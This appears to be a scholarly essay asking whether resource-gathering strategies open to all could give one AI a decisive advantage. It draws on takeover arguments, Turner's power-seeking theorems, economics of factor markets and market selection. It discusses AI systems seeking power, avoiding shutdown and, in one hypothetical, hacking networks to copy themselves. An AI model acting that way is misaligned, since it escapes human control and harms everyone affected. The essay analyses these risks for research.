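# Whether resource-gathering strategies open to everyone can give one AI a decisive advantage

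## The argument that a strategy open to all gives no one an edge

Money, computing power, skilled staff and physical security help with almost any project. Gathering them is a prediction-light strategy, meaning one that pays off in most possible futures and so needs no accurate long-range forecast. Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) worry that a capable AI system would adopt such a strategy and end up with power over everyone else. One objection is that governments, companies and other AI systems want the same resources and can gather them too.

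This dispute is about relative advantage, meaning a gain in one party's share of a resource rather than in the amount it holds. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead in technology and other assets large enough to allow complete world domination. Whether a technology gives such a lead depends on what everyone else has. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today.

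### Why long-range planning may not pay

In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that superior intelligence would give an AI little advantage in long-term strategy. They accept that AI may come to outperform all humans in many fields, and they assume for the sake of argument that someone will build a system able to carry out plans lasting years. But they deny that such a system would beat people who have AI tools of their own.

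Barak and Edelman's argument depends on a distinction between short-term and long-term goals. A short-term goal ends in a product that others can judge on its merits, such as a bridge design, a piece of software, or a mix of stocks to hold for a week. A long-term goal, such as raising a company's market value over a decade, requires a strategy that no one can assess with confidence until someone has tried it. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing against a firm with AI at every level. They expect the all-AI firm to have at most a small advantage.

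Their reason is that information-processing skill brings diminishing returns as the horizon lengthens. The further ahead a forecaster looks, the more skill it takes to make the best possible forecast, and the worse that best forecast is. Beyond some point in a chaotic system, even the best forecaster does no better than a simple baseline, such as the long-run average, which takes only modest skill to use. In weather, their model case, heavy computation improves forecasts days to weeks ahead but not beyond that. A chess engine can sacrifice its queen because it has worked through the possible replies, but a company that planned this way would be relying on a tree of moves and countermoves that events would soon upset.

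Their evidence from human careers is weaker. They cite army entrance tests of Swedish men, on which chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and medical doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. They argue that if raw cognitive skill were the key to leadership, top executives would come from the top 0.1% of scorers. A commenter on the copy of Barak and Edelman's essay at LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI risk debate takes place, replied that if leadership takes anything besides intelligence, selection for the other traits will pull down the average score even where more intelligence helps at every level. That seems right, and in any case no sample of Swedish executives could settle what happens far outside the human range. The argument from chaos is stronger. Another commenter pointed out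 that it implies humans are already close to optimal at long-term strategy, and that a brain the size of Jupiter would make a chief executive not much better than a person.

### Resources that help with almost any goal

Even if Barak and Edelman are right about forecasting, an AI might still get ahead without forecasting much. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar argument in a comment on the LessWrong copy. She argued that chaos wipes out information about the starting point in systems whose states stay within bounds, but that acquiring resources and developing technology have no upper bound on any scale that matters here, and that economic output has long kept growing without settling down. If she is right, a lead in resources need not fade the way a weather forecast's accuracy does.

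Barak replied that the future has a predictable component, which changes over time but which a fairly simple baseline tracks well, and a chaotic component, which is only noise over the long run. This defends the claim about forecasting, but it also leaves a trend that anyone can try to profit from, and both sides can easily track that trend with a simple baseline.

A third commenter, trying to answer as the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky would, argued more bluntly that a superintelligent system with no edge in long plans would make short plans where it did have an edge, such as breaking into computer networks and running its own code on as many machines as it could. Barak and Edelman had classed this sort of activity as long-term. In a footnote, they list founding many companies to earn large amounts of money among the things that planning a takeover might require. The takeover is certainly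 a long plan, but earning the money may not be, since anyone can measure each quarter's profit when the quarter ends.

The full answer is that general-purpose resources can substitute for foresight. Neither comment states all of it, so this version is a reconstruction. It relies on an older idea, instrumental convergence. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, proposed in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would share certain drives, and Bostrom gave the thesis its usual form in 2012. Some intermediate aims, such as survival, resources and better technology, raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

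The inference is open to question. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims: that resources would help with many goals, that agents will pursue resources, and, much more strongly, that agents will pursue them to a degree that disempowers humanity. Money would help with many of his own goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the instrumental convergence thesis but doubts that it predicts much, because one cannot always rank an agent's options by the power they give without knowing its goals. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. The argument that rivals can use the same strategies casts doubt on whether any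 AI would have that chance.

The best-known attempt to prove something here is by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They work with Markov decision processes, which are models in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. A reward function $R$ assigns a reward to every state and so stands for a goal. They define the power of a state $s$ as

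$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the most reward the agent can collect from $s$ onwards under goal $R$, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. The expectation is an average over possible goals. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the state the agent already occupies, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite. Power in this sense is the average ability to achieve a range of goals.

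For example, suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state, such as being switched off, collects that state's reward forever, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in gets the higher of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With three states to choose from, the average is 3/4. Each additional option increases power, but by less than the one before.

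Turner and colleagues then show that if one state offers every option another does, up to a relabelling of states, plus some more, it has at least as much power for most goals. "Most" here means that, for any distribution over goals, at least as many of the possible ways to shuffle rewards among the states favour the state with more options as favour the other. Under similar conditions, actions that keep options open also tend to be optimal. Since shutdown is usually a dead end, avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions. In Pac-Man, for example, staying alive is optimal for most reward functions, including ones very unlike the game's real score. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the results from perfectly optimal agents to a wide range of decision procedures.

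Thorstad objects to predicting an agent's behaviour by counting the states it can reach. His example replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave, each a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the same theorem makes entering it optimal under most reward functions. It seems far more likely that the number of reachable states is a poor guide to what an agent will do than that designers could neutralise dangerous agents by adding such a network. This objection weakens the theorems more than it weakens the everyday observation that money and computing power are useful.

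The theorems are also limited as evidence about relative advantage because they concern a single agent. Other parties appear only as part of the environment, with no plans of their own and no interest in the same resources. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents which care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They add that no one yet formally understands if, when or why agents seeking power in their sense tend to disempower others.

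### The reply that rivals can gather too

An AI that earns money and buys computing power does nothing its competitors cannot do. Barak and Edelman's essay does not put the reply in this form, so the following is a reconstruction. It combines their point that the AI's opponents will have AI as well with the efficient-market premise that a strategy everyone can follow earns no one an excess return, meaning a return above what competitors earn on the same resources at the same risk. Laid out in steps, the open-to-all argument is:

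1. Following a prediction-light strategy takes no knowledge that rivals lack.
2. Rivals therefore follow it too, and earn the same return on what they hold.
3. If every holding grows at the same rate, no one's share changes.
4. Whether a party prevails depends on its share, not on the amount it holds.

On this argument, a strategy open to everyone would leave them all where they started relative to each other. Barak made a similar point about computer security in the LessWrong discussion. Attackers and defenders would both have AI tools, which would strengthen both sides without necessarily shifting the balance between them.

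The argument depends mostly on the claim that rivals earn the same return. Everyone can try to gather computing power, but some will do it better. Barak and Edelman themselves expect AI to excel at the short-term work, such as engineering, hacking and marketing, through which an agent would gather resources. The limits of forecasting therefore cannot support the argument, which depends instead on their expectation that people will have short-term AI about as good as anything the rival system has. The one reason they give is that engineers may be able to extract powerful short-term modules from a long-term system and use them without its goals.

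One commenter noted that people's tools do not reliably do what their users want, which makes them less useful to people than equal raw capability would suggest. Another thought that people with AI advisers would do better than an AI acting alone, because they would seem less dangerous and so win others' trust more easily. Each is a reason to expect one side's holdings to grow faster, and the open-to-all argument does not show which effect is larger.

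In a 2021 project that Turner mentored, *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Jacob Stavrianos redefined power for settings with several agents. A player's power is the best expected reward that player could get, averaged over possible goals, given how the others are playing. He then looked at constant-sum games, in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. Each player's power is at least that player's expected reward, and equals it only if the player is already responding to the others in the best way. The players' combined power is therefore at least the constant total, and equals it only at a Nash equilibrium, where no one could do better by changing strategy alone.

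In chess between two beginners, a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, so the payoffs add up to 0. Yet each beginner could win by playing well against the other's mistakes, so each has power close to 1 and their total power is close to 2. This surplus disappears as the players improve. Stavrianos concludes that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter, and that one player's gain then tends to be another's loss.

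Shares of a resource always add up to 100%, so a contest over shares is constant-sum even when the total amount is growing. The theorem supports part of the open-to-all argument, because competent rivals make no mistakes to exploit. But it does not imply that the players end up with equal shares. Even at equilibrium, one player can get nearly everything if it started in a better position or has better moves available.

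### Shares and growth rates

Some simple arithmetic turns the argument into something one can check against cases. Let one party's holdings grow at a continuous rate $g$ and everyone else's combined holdings at a rate $h$. The ratio between the two then grows at the rate $g - h$. If $s$ is the party's share of the total, that ratio is $s/(1-s)$, the odds of the share, and so

$$\ln\frac{s_t}{1-s_t} = \ln\frac{s_0}{1-s_0} + (g-h)\,t.$$

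The log-odds of a party's share of a resource rise linearly, at a rate equal to the gap in growth rates. A party that starts with 0.1% has log-odds of −6.91, and it reaches 50% when its log-odds reach 0. This takes 6.91 divided by the gap, which is about 138 years for a gap of 5 percentage points and about 14 years for a gap of 50.

| Starting share | Years to reach 50%, gap of 5 points | Gap of 20 points | Gap of 50 points |
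|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 184 | 46 | 18 |
| 0.1% | 138 | 35 | 14 |
| 1% | 92 | 23 | 9 |
| 10% | 44 | 11 | 4 |

These are continuous rates. With annual compounding, growth of 10% against 5% gives a continuous gap of about 4.65 percentage points, and the 138 years become 148.

If $g$ equals $h$, the share stays constant, however fast both grow. If everyone multiplied their computing power a thousandfold, a party that started with 0.1% of the world's total would still have 0.1%. In continuous rates, a party growing at 105% a year while everyone else grows at 100% gains share no faster than if it grew at 5% while everyone else stood still. A prediction-light strategy that adds 30 percentage points to everyone's growth rate therefore makes the world richer without changing anyone's share.

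The effect of a gap in annual growth rates depends on how long it lasts as well as how large it is. With a 5-point gap, a party that starts with 0.1% of the total needs about 94 years to reach a tenth and another 44 to reach half, so it would look like a minor player for most of that time. A 50-point gap that lasts only five years, because rivals copy the method or the best opportunities run out, raises the same party's share from 0.1% to about 1.2% and leaves it there. Seizing resources works faster than growth because it reduces everyone else's holdings while adding to one's own.

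The decisive share of a resource is the fraction at which its holder can prevail over everyone else combined in a given contest. Half is a convenient marker, but the decisive share may be well above or well below 50%. It could be very low if a modest sum buys a weapon that the others cannot defend against. In that case, the amount a party holds would matter after all, and the last step of the open-to-all argument would fail.

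To understand an actual contest over resources, we need to know whether one party's holdings grew faster than everyone else's and why, what stopped that growth and how soon, and how large a share was enough to prevail.

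## Rival firms bidding for the same resources

The open-to-all argument relies on the assumption that rivals who follow the same strategy earn the same return. That assumption comes from financial economics, where it applies to shares and other securities. In the 1980s researchers in business strategy extended it to whatever firms buy to compete, such as land, technology and other companies, and have argued ever since about when it fails.

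### What an efficient market rules out

The economist Eugene Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information. Competition among buyers makes this plausible. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, efficient markets, and the Nobel Prize* explains that traders who see a sign that an asset will be worth more later will buy it, which pushes the price up until they can no longer profit from the sign.

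Nobody can test that definition as it stands, so Fama made it more specific. Let $\Phi_t$ be the information available at time $t$ and $r_{t+1}$ an asset's return over the next period. The market sets a price at which buyers can expect some normal return, which depends on the asset's risk. The excess return $z_{t+1}$ is the difference between the actual return and this normal one, and in an efficient market it averages zero:

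$$z_{t+1} = r_{t+1} - \mathbb{E}[r_{t+1}\mid\Phi_t], \qquad \mathbb{E}[z_{t+1}\mid\Phi_t] = 0.$$

The second equation has content, though it looks like a tautology, because the normal return is the one built into the market price. It means that the market has used all the information in $\Phi_t$. A trading rule based only on $\Phi_t$ sets the amount invested in each asset before the excess returns arrive. Each excess return averages zero, so their weighted sum does too, and the rule's expected excess return is zero.

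The efficient market hypothesis allows everyone to get richer. If the normal return is 7%, anyone who invests can expect 7%. An AI investing on public information could expect to do as well as anyone else taking the same risks, but no better.

Fama distinguished three versions of the hypothesis by what $\Phi_t$ contains. In the weak form it contains only past prices, in the semi-strong form all public information, and in the strong form private information too. He found no important evidence against the first two and limited evidence against the third, though he called the hypothesis extreme and did not expect it to be literally true. It would certainly hold if trading cost nothing, information were free and everyone agreed on what the information meant, but it could also hold without these conditions.

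In 1980 Grossman and Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that the cost of information is a problem for the theory. If prices already contained everything worth knowing, nobody would earn anything by paying to find it out, so people would stop paying. But that situation couldn't last either, because prices would then contain no information and paying for it would become worthwhile.

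In their model, a risky asset pays $\theta + \varepsilon$. A trader can learn $\theta$ by paying a cost $c$, while nobody can learn $\varepsilon$ in advance. Traders who do not pay see only the price. A high price might mean that informed traders have seen a high $\theta$, or just that few units are on the market, so the price gives away part of what the informed know. Traders keep switching to whichever group is better off until the two are equally well off. In the case that Grossman and Stiglitz solve fully, this happens when

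$$\frac{\text{Var}(\text{payoff}\mid\text{price})}{\text{Var}(\text{payoff}\mid\theta)} = e^{2ac},$$

where $a$ measures how much traders dislike risk. If $ac$ is 0.05, someone who sees only the price faces about 10.5% more variance than someone who has paid. As information gets cheaper, the ratio approaches 1.

So informed traders earn more, but only enough to cover what they spent on information. All the traders in the model face the same cost. A party that could learn $\theta$ for less than its rivals would keep the difference, and Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel at this kind of short-term analysis. If everyone could learn $\theta$ equally cheaply, prices would become more informative and the difference would disappear.

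### Paying full price for a good plan

Barney (1986), in *Strategic Factor Markets*, applied this reasoning to business strategy. He pointed out that before a firm can carry out a plan, it must acquire the necessary resources in what he called a strategic factor market. Most writers on strategy at the time focused instead on how a firm could escape competition in the market for its products. If the factor market is perfect, the resources cost about as much as they will earn. Even a plan that ends in a monopoly then yields no excess return, because the resource prices already include the expected monopoly profits.

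Barney found that a firm can gain an advantage over rivals bidding for the same resources through luck, but that the only systematic way is to predict more accurately what a resource will be worth. He argued that a firm might make better predictions than its rivals by studying its own skills and capabilities, but not by studying the competitive environment, presumably because any firm can study the same industry.

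A simple auction shows what the argument covers. Several firms bid openly for a site, and the price rises until only one is left.

| What the site is worth | Who knows it | Price | Winner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to every bidder | Everyone | 100 | 0 |
| 130 to every bidder | One bidder; the rest think 100 | Just over 100 | About 30 |
| 130 to every bidder | Everyone | 130 | 0 |
| 130 to one bidder, 100 to the rest | Everyone | Just over 100 | About 30 |
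| 130 to two bidders, 100 to the rest | Everyone | 130 | 0 |

The bidder in the second row has an informational advantage, meaning that it knows something about a resource's future value that the price does not yet reflect. Getting this information can be expensive. Ross (2011), in *On Evaluation Costs in Strategic Factor Markets*, gives the examples of another company, an independent inventor's patent and land beside a planned highway exit, which a responsible buyer must spend time and money assessing. The bidder can also lose its advantage, since rivals who see it bidding eagerly may guess why and raise their own bids.

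In the fourth row, by contrast, the site is worth 130 to one firm because that firm already owns the factory next door. This is a private value, meaning what a resource is worth to a particular holder because of what that holder already has or can do. The firm needs no secret or better forecast. Even if its rivals know the site is worth 130 to the firm, they will stop bidding at 100 because that is all it is worth to them.

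Barney's 1986 article does not treat this as a separate case. It lists several apparent exceptions, including firms that control unique resources, plans that only a few firms attempt and firms with access to cheaper capital, and classes them all as special cases of differing expectations. That is hard to reconcile with the fourth row, where all firms have the same expectations. In *Returns to bidding firms in mergers and acquisitions*, Barney (1988) argued that a firm buying another gains if the benefit of combining them is unexpected, or if it is uniquely valuable to that buyer and either private or impossible to imitate. These conditions include the fourth row, where everyone knows about the benefit but nobody can imitate it.

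The winning firm gains 30 today and its rivals do not, and for relative advantage it matters little how the firm came to own its factory. The earlier view may still be right about where profits come from. The firm must have acquired the factory at some point, and it would have paid more if everyone had then foreseen that the neighbouring site would come up for sale. On that view, the gain of 30 is a delayed reward for past foresight or luck.

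A firm that could grow everything it owned by 30% a year, while everyone else stood still, would go from 0.1% of the total to half in about 26 years. But a firm tends to place extra value on particular things, such as the one site next door, and can't expect that return on everything it owns. A dollar is worth the same to every firm unless one has a better use for it.

### When the seller knows too

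The auction also leaves out the seller's choices. A seller who knows that one bidder values the site at 130 may refuse to sell it for 100. Foss (2006), in *More on Strategic Factor Markets*, objected that Barney's article treated every imperfection as a matter of information and omitted bargaining power.

Adegbesan (2007), in *Strategic Factor Markets*, worked out the limits of bargaining. His model matches each unit of a resource with at most one firm, and he looks for divisions of the gains that no group of buyers and sellers could improve on by trading among themselves. If a seller has one site and no other use for it, and two bidders value it at 130 and 100, any price from 100 to 130 qualifies. The seller gets at least 100 because the second bidder would pay that much, and how the seller and the higher bidder divide the other 30 depends on who bargains better.

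The firm that values a site most gains more when more sites are for sale. Suppose there are two identical sites, and three firms value a site at 130, 110 and 100 respectively. The price must lie between 100 and 110, since above 110 the second firm drops out and below 100 the third comes in. The first firm therefore gains at least 20, however badly it bargains. If there are more sites than firms, the firms keep the whole gain. Adegbesan concludes that buyers can profit without better expectations when a resource is a better fit for what they already have than for what their competitors have. Asmussen (2015), in *Strategic Factor Markets, Scale Free Resources, and Economic Performance*, describes a similar shift in the focus of the wider research, from better information towards differences in what a resource is worth to each buyer.

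Rivalry can also push the price of a resource above what it earns in use. Asmussen describes a 2013 model by Olivier Chatain in which each firm bids extra to keep a resource away from a competitor. Suppose a site would add 100 to the profits of whichever of two rivals got it and take 20 from the other's. Each would then pay up to 120. At that price, both firms end up 20 worse off than before, so neither gains on the other and the seller benefits at their expense.

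Asmussen's own model concerns resources that a seller can supply to several firms at once, such as a chip design. He notes that the British designer ARM had sold its technology to 191 companies, including Apple and Samsung, which used it against each other. In the model the seller first names a price, two firms then decide whether to buy, and finally they compete for customers. One version uses Cournot competition, in which each firm chooses how much to produce and the total determines the price. The following numbers apply his set-up to two identical firms with unit costs of 0.5 and a technology that cuts a buyer's costs by 0.1, with profits multiplied by 1,000:

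| | Firm A's profit | Firm B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither buys | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Only A buys | 54.4, less the fee | 17.8 |
| Both buy | 40.0, less the fee | 40.0, less the fee |

The seller does best by charging just under 22.2, the difference between 40.0 and 17.8. At that fee, each firm is better off buying, regardless of what the other does. Both buy, and each is left with about 17.8, which is 36% less than if the technology had never existed. The open-to-all argument holds for the two buyers, who stay level with each other, but the seller takes all of the benefit and some of the buyers' old profits.

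If one firm starts ahead, whether it stays ahead depends on the kind of resource for sale. Asmussen calls a resource additive if it cuts both firms' costs by the same amount, so the leader keeps its cost advantage when both buy it. A supplantive resource replaces whatever made the leader better and brings any buyer's costs down to the same level, so the laggard catches up when both buy it.

### Assets that firms have to build

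In *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (1989), Dierickx and Cool objected that some of the most important resources have no market. Barney had mentioned corporate reputations as something a firm might acquire in a strategic factor market. Dierickx and Cool asked whether a business school known for its teaching could buy a reputation for research. Firms can hire labour, but staff learn on the job much of what makes them useful, and customers' trust comes only from a history of honest dealing.

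They compare such assets to the water in a bathtub. A firm can change its research spending overnight, like turning a tap, but its know-how changes only as spending accumulates, and some always leaks away as technology becomes obsolete. How easily a rival can catch up depends on how the asset accumulates.

Dierickx and Cool describe one obstacle to catching up, which they call time-compression diseconomies. Spending at twice the rate for half the time produces less than spending steadily, and they cite earlier studies of research and development that found this. Suppose each year adds the square root of that year's spending to a firm's know-how. Spending 1 a year for four years adds 4, but spending all 4 in a single year adds only 2. A rival that starts late can therefore spend as much as the leader and still have less know-how.

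Asset mass efficiencies make it easier for a firm to add to an asset it already has a lot of. A firm with much know-how is better placed to make the next breakthrough, and a product with many users attracts more users. These efficiencies do not necessarily imply increasing returns, in which a larger holder grows proportionally faster because it is larger. They can also be present when the larger firm's share stays the same or falls.

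If a firm with a stock of 100 and a firm with a stock of 10 each add the square root of their stock every year, the larger firm adds 10 and the smaller adds 3.2. The larger firm grows by 10% and the smaller by 32%, so the larger firm's share falls. If both add a tenth of their stock, their shares stay constant. The larger firm's share rises only if additions increase more than proportionally with stock. If additions are proportional to the stock raised to the power 1.2, for example, the larger firm grows by about 16% when the smaller grows by 10%. Relative advantage therefore depends on which case applies, and "success breeds success" does not settle that.

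The growth of one asset can also depend on a firm's other assets, so buying the inputs to that asset may not be enough. For example, some product improvements begin as customers' suggestions, so a firm without a wide service network may find it harder to build technical know-how, however much it spends on research. Sometimes even the leading firm does not know what made its asset grow, so its rivals have nothing definite to copy.

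A lead can still be lost. Dierickx and Cool note that a lead is harder to hold when the asset decays quickly, especially if it is slow to build, unless the leader can maintain its stock more cheaply than others can. Rivals may also find a substitute. Xerox had an extensive network for servicing its copiers, but Canon designed copiers that needed less service, so it could compete without a similar network.

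Dierickx and Cool concede in a footnote that Barney's reasoning extends easily from competition in buying resources to competition in building them. According to Adegbesan, Barney made the same point in a 1989 reply. Building an asset also costs money, and a firm that profits after those costs must have had better expectations or luck when it began. If every firm had foreseen how valuable an early lead would be, they would all have raced for it and spent as much on the race as the lead was worth.

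The two positions are compatible because they concern different stages. Margaret Peteraf, another strategy researcher, includes both stages in her model of lasting advantage, which requires limits on competition both before and after a firm takes up its position. For the open-to-all argument, this means that steadily building useful assets may give nobody a lead when all the parties start level and at the same time. But a party that is already ahead can keep its lead while everyone follows the same strategy, and under increasing returns it can widen that lead, without forecasting better than the others.

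### Resources whose best use has no price

Barney's argument also depends on prices reflecting what a resource could earn in its best use. Denrell, Fang and Winter (2003), in *The economics of strategic opportunity*, argue that prices often cannot do this, because the best use may be something nobody has tried. For example, an old patent may sell for 10 because it earns that much in its present use. If it would be worth 50 combined with another firm's unusual equipment, but nobody has thought of combining them, supply still equals demand at a price of 10.

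Such bargains can be ruled out only if someone has considered every possible use of every good. Denrell and colleagues call this condition "exhaustive entrepreneurship" and think it wildly implausible. Working out a resource's value from all its possible uses would take enormous computing capacity and, more importantly, knowledge of which combinations are possible. They compare it to solving a large planning problem without knowing which moves are available or what each move yields.

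Denrell and colleagues expect the remaining opportunities to lie mostly in combinations of resources, and they expect a firm that already holds an unusual resource to find them. It usually holds that resource for some unrelated reason, such as an accident of its history or a lack of the money needed to compete in the normal way. Finding the opportunity is then partly luck, though the firm also has to be searching for something, notice what has turned up and be flexible enough to change course. They add that the most successful firms may therefore be poor models, since these firms often got their unusual resources through necessity or mistake.

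This both helps and hurts the case for a strategy that relies little on prediction. Spare money and computing power make it easier to act on an unexpected find, and an AI that could examine many more combinations than its rivals might make more such finds. But money and computing power have active markets and well-known uses, so Denrell and colleagues would not look for bargains there. A party that gathered only what everyone else was gathering would also have few unusual resources.

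### AI that every firm can buy

Barney and co-authors applied the resource argument to AI in *Why AI Will Not Provide Sustainable Competitive Advantage* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2025). They argue that an advantage lasts only if it is valuable, unique to one organisation and impossible for others to imitate. They are sure that AI is valuable but think it fails the other two conditions, because the hardware will spread, researchers publish their methods and engineers change jobs. Small models are also improving so quickly that some with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) match older ones with 70 billion. Proprietary data is the strongest barrier they consider, and they expect it to weaken as models need less data.

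They conclude that AI may lift the whole market but will make companies more alike. Their main example is a group of start-ups selling cheap AI therapists that are built on similar platforms and perform about equally well. The winner might be the company with the best referral network. They argue that lasting differences will come from human creativity and drive.

Much of this argument depends on the claim that every serious technical advance eventually becomes equally accessible to every company. Personal computers and the internet fit that description well, but semiconductor factories, another of the examples given, do not. Any company can buy chips, but very few can make the most advanced ones, and access to a product falls well short of control over its production.

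The word "ultimately" also matters, because the authors accept that early users of AI may have temporary advantages. For a firm's profit margins, it may be enough to know that these advantages will fade. But a party that grows faster for only a few years keeps the share of a resource it gained in that time.

Even with equal access, AI would not be equally valuable to everyone. A company with better data, more laboratories or more customers may get more out of the same model (the fourth row of the auction table). Selling AI to everyone preserves the leaders' advantage if AI is additive in Asmussen's sense, but lets the laggards catch up if it is supplantive. The therapist example rests on an assumption close to the supplantive case. AI seems likely to be supplantive in some industries and additive in others, so the general conclusion that it makes companies alike is too strong.

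Two points in the MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East article are also out of date now that much stronger models exist. The article cites GPT-4 and Gemini as only a few percentage points better than their predecessors on standard benchmarks, and it describes AI as good at recombining existing patterns but still worse than people at going beyond them. If AI can supply the creativity too, either every company can buy it, which would make companies even more alike, or the difference between companies depends on who has the better AI.

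The article is mainly about firms using AI that others can also get. A developer with the best model can keep it for its own use or choose whom to sell it to and at what price. In the Cournot example, equal access kept the two buyers level with each other, while the seller collected more than the whole benefit.

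## Investors competing for a share of total wealth

Investors compete repeatedly for shares of total wealth, whereas firms bidding for a site or a patent compete for one resource at a time, so a small difference between two investors can compound. Economists have long argued that financial markets therefore move wealth towards the best forecasters until those forecasters set the prices. Blume and Easley (2008) call this the market selection hypothesis in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, which surveys the research on when it holds, much of it their own.

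### How one trader gains on another

In the survey's simplest example, each round has two possible outcomes, like a coin toss. Before the toss, traders can buy tickets that pay 1 if the coin lands heads and tickets that pay 1 if it lands tails. Trader $i$ begins the round with wealth $w_i$, spends a fraction $\beta_i$ of it on tickets and consumes the rest.

The traders have logarithmic utility, which means that doubling their consumption is worth the same to them whether they are rich or poor. Suppose a trader thinks heads has probability $p$, and puts a fraction $x$ of their savings on heads at a price of $q_H$ per ticket and the rest on tails at $q_T$. They choose $x$ to maximise

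$$p\ln\frac{x}{q_H} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-x}{q_T}.$$

The prices only add constants to this expression, so they do not affect the best choice, which is $x = p$. A trader who thinks heads is 60% likely puts 60% of their savings on heads and 40% on tails, whatever the tickets cost. This is the Kelly rule, named after John Kelly, who showed in 1956 that it gives a gambler's wealth the highest long-run growth rate. A trader with the same belief who maximised expected wealth instead would put everything on heads whenever a heads ticket cost less than 0.60. They would have a higher expected return but lose everything the first time the coin landed tails.

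If outcome $s$ occurs, and trader $i$ had given it probability $p_i(s)$, their wealth becomes $\beta_i\,p_i(s)\,w_i/q(s)$. Everyone pays the same price $q(s)$, so it cancels when we compare two traders:

$$\frac{w_i'}{w_j'} = \frac{\beta_i}{\beta_j}\times\frac{p_i(s)}{p_j(s)}\times\frac{w_i}{w_j}.$$

After each round, the ratio of two investors' wealth is multiplied by the ratio of their savings rates and by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. Blume and Easley derive the probability factor for investors who save at the same rate, and letting the rates differ adds only the savings factor.

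If two traders have the same beliefs and save at the same rate, both factors equal 1 and neither ever gains on the other. This is an exact version of the open-to-all argument. In this model, one trader can gain on the other only by forecasting better or saving more.

### Information and patience

Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time. Trader A knows this, while trader B thinks the coin is fair. Heads multiplies the ratio of A's wealth to B's by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The average gain in log terms is

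$$0.6\ln 1.2 + 0.4\ln 0.8 \approx 0.0201$$

per round. If A starts with 0.1% of all wealth, the log-odds of A's share must rise by 6.91 to reach half, which takes about 343 rounds.

| Trader A | Trader B | A's average log gain per round | Rounds for A to go from 0.1% to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes 60%, saves 96% | Believes 50%, saves 96% | 0.0201 | 343 |
| Believes 60%, saves 96% | Believes 55%, saves 96% | 0.0051 | 1,356 |
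| Believes 60%, saves 98% | Believes 60%, saves 96% | 0.0206 | 335 |
| Believes 50%, saves 98% | Believes 60%, saves 96% | 0.0005 | About 14,300 |

In the third row, the traders agree about the coin, but A saves 98% of its wealth each round and B saves 96%. A reaches half of the total wealth slightly sooner than in the first row, so saving more can make up for having no better information. In the last row, A is the more patient trader but is wrong about the coin. A still ends up with nearly all the money, though very slowly, so the price of a heads ticket settles near 0.50, which is wrong.

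Patience is also more reliable. In the third row, A gains in every round, however the coin lands. In the first row, luck matters so much that after 343 rounds A's share would fall between about 2.5% and 97.5% in only around two-thirds of cases.

The second row is the most relevant to a world in which everyone has AI tools. Halving the gap between the two forecasts, from 10 percentage points to 5, cuts A's gain to about a quarter. As rivals catch up, the gain from better forecasting therefore shrinks faster than the gap itself. To offset the 5-point gap, B would only have to save about 96.5% instead of 96%.

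But the advantage from saving more is limited. If everyone else spends 4% of their wealth each round, the wealth of a trader who spends nothing grows by only about 4.2% per round relative to theirs. The trader needs about 169 rounds to go from 0.1% of total wealth to half, which is slow if a round is a year. The open-to-all argument also depends on rivals following any strategy they can. Saving more takes no special knowledge, but it means consuming less, so rivals may prefer not to do it.

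A correct forecast also does little for any one trader if many others share it. Blume and Easley show that if several traders know the true odds, their combined share of wealth approaches 100%, but forecasting gives none of them an edge over the others in the group. Among traders who start out ignorant and learn from the same tosses, those with fewer unknowns to estimate learn faster and eventually drive out the rest. But because all of them are converging on the truth, this advantage grows only with the logarithm of time. By a rough calculation from Blume and Easley's formula, a trader with one fewer unknown would need on the order of a million rounds to go from 0.1% of total wealth to half.

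### When the best forecaster loses

Logarithmic utility makes the example easy to solve, but the main result does not depend on it. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) showed that beliefs and patience alone determine who survives when markets are complete and endowments are bounded. Markets are complete when traders can bet on every possible outcome, directly or by combining assets. Endowments are bounded when the total quantity of goods available each round stays between two fixed positive limits.

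For a repeated coin toss, each trader then has a survival index,

$$s_i = \ln\beta_i - \sum_s \pi(s)\ln\frac{\pi(s)}{p_i(s)},$$

where $\pi(s)$ is the true probability of outcome $s$ and $\beta_i$ is the trader's discount factor, the weight they give to the next round relative to this one. (With logarithmic utility, this equals their savings rate.) The sum measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth, and is zero if they are correct. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market eventually consumes almost nothing. A taste for risk makes no difference.

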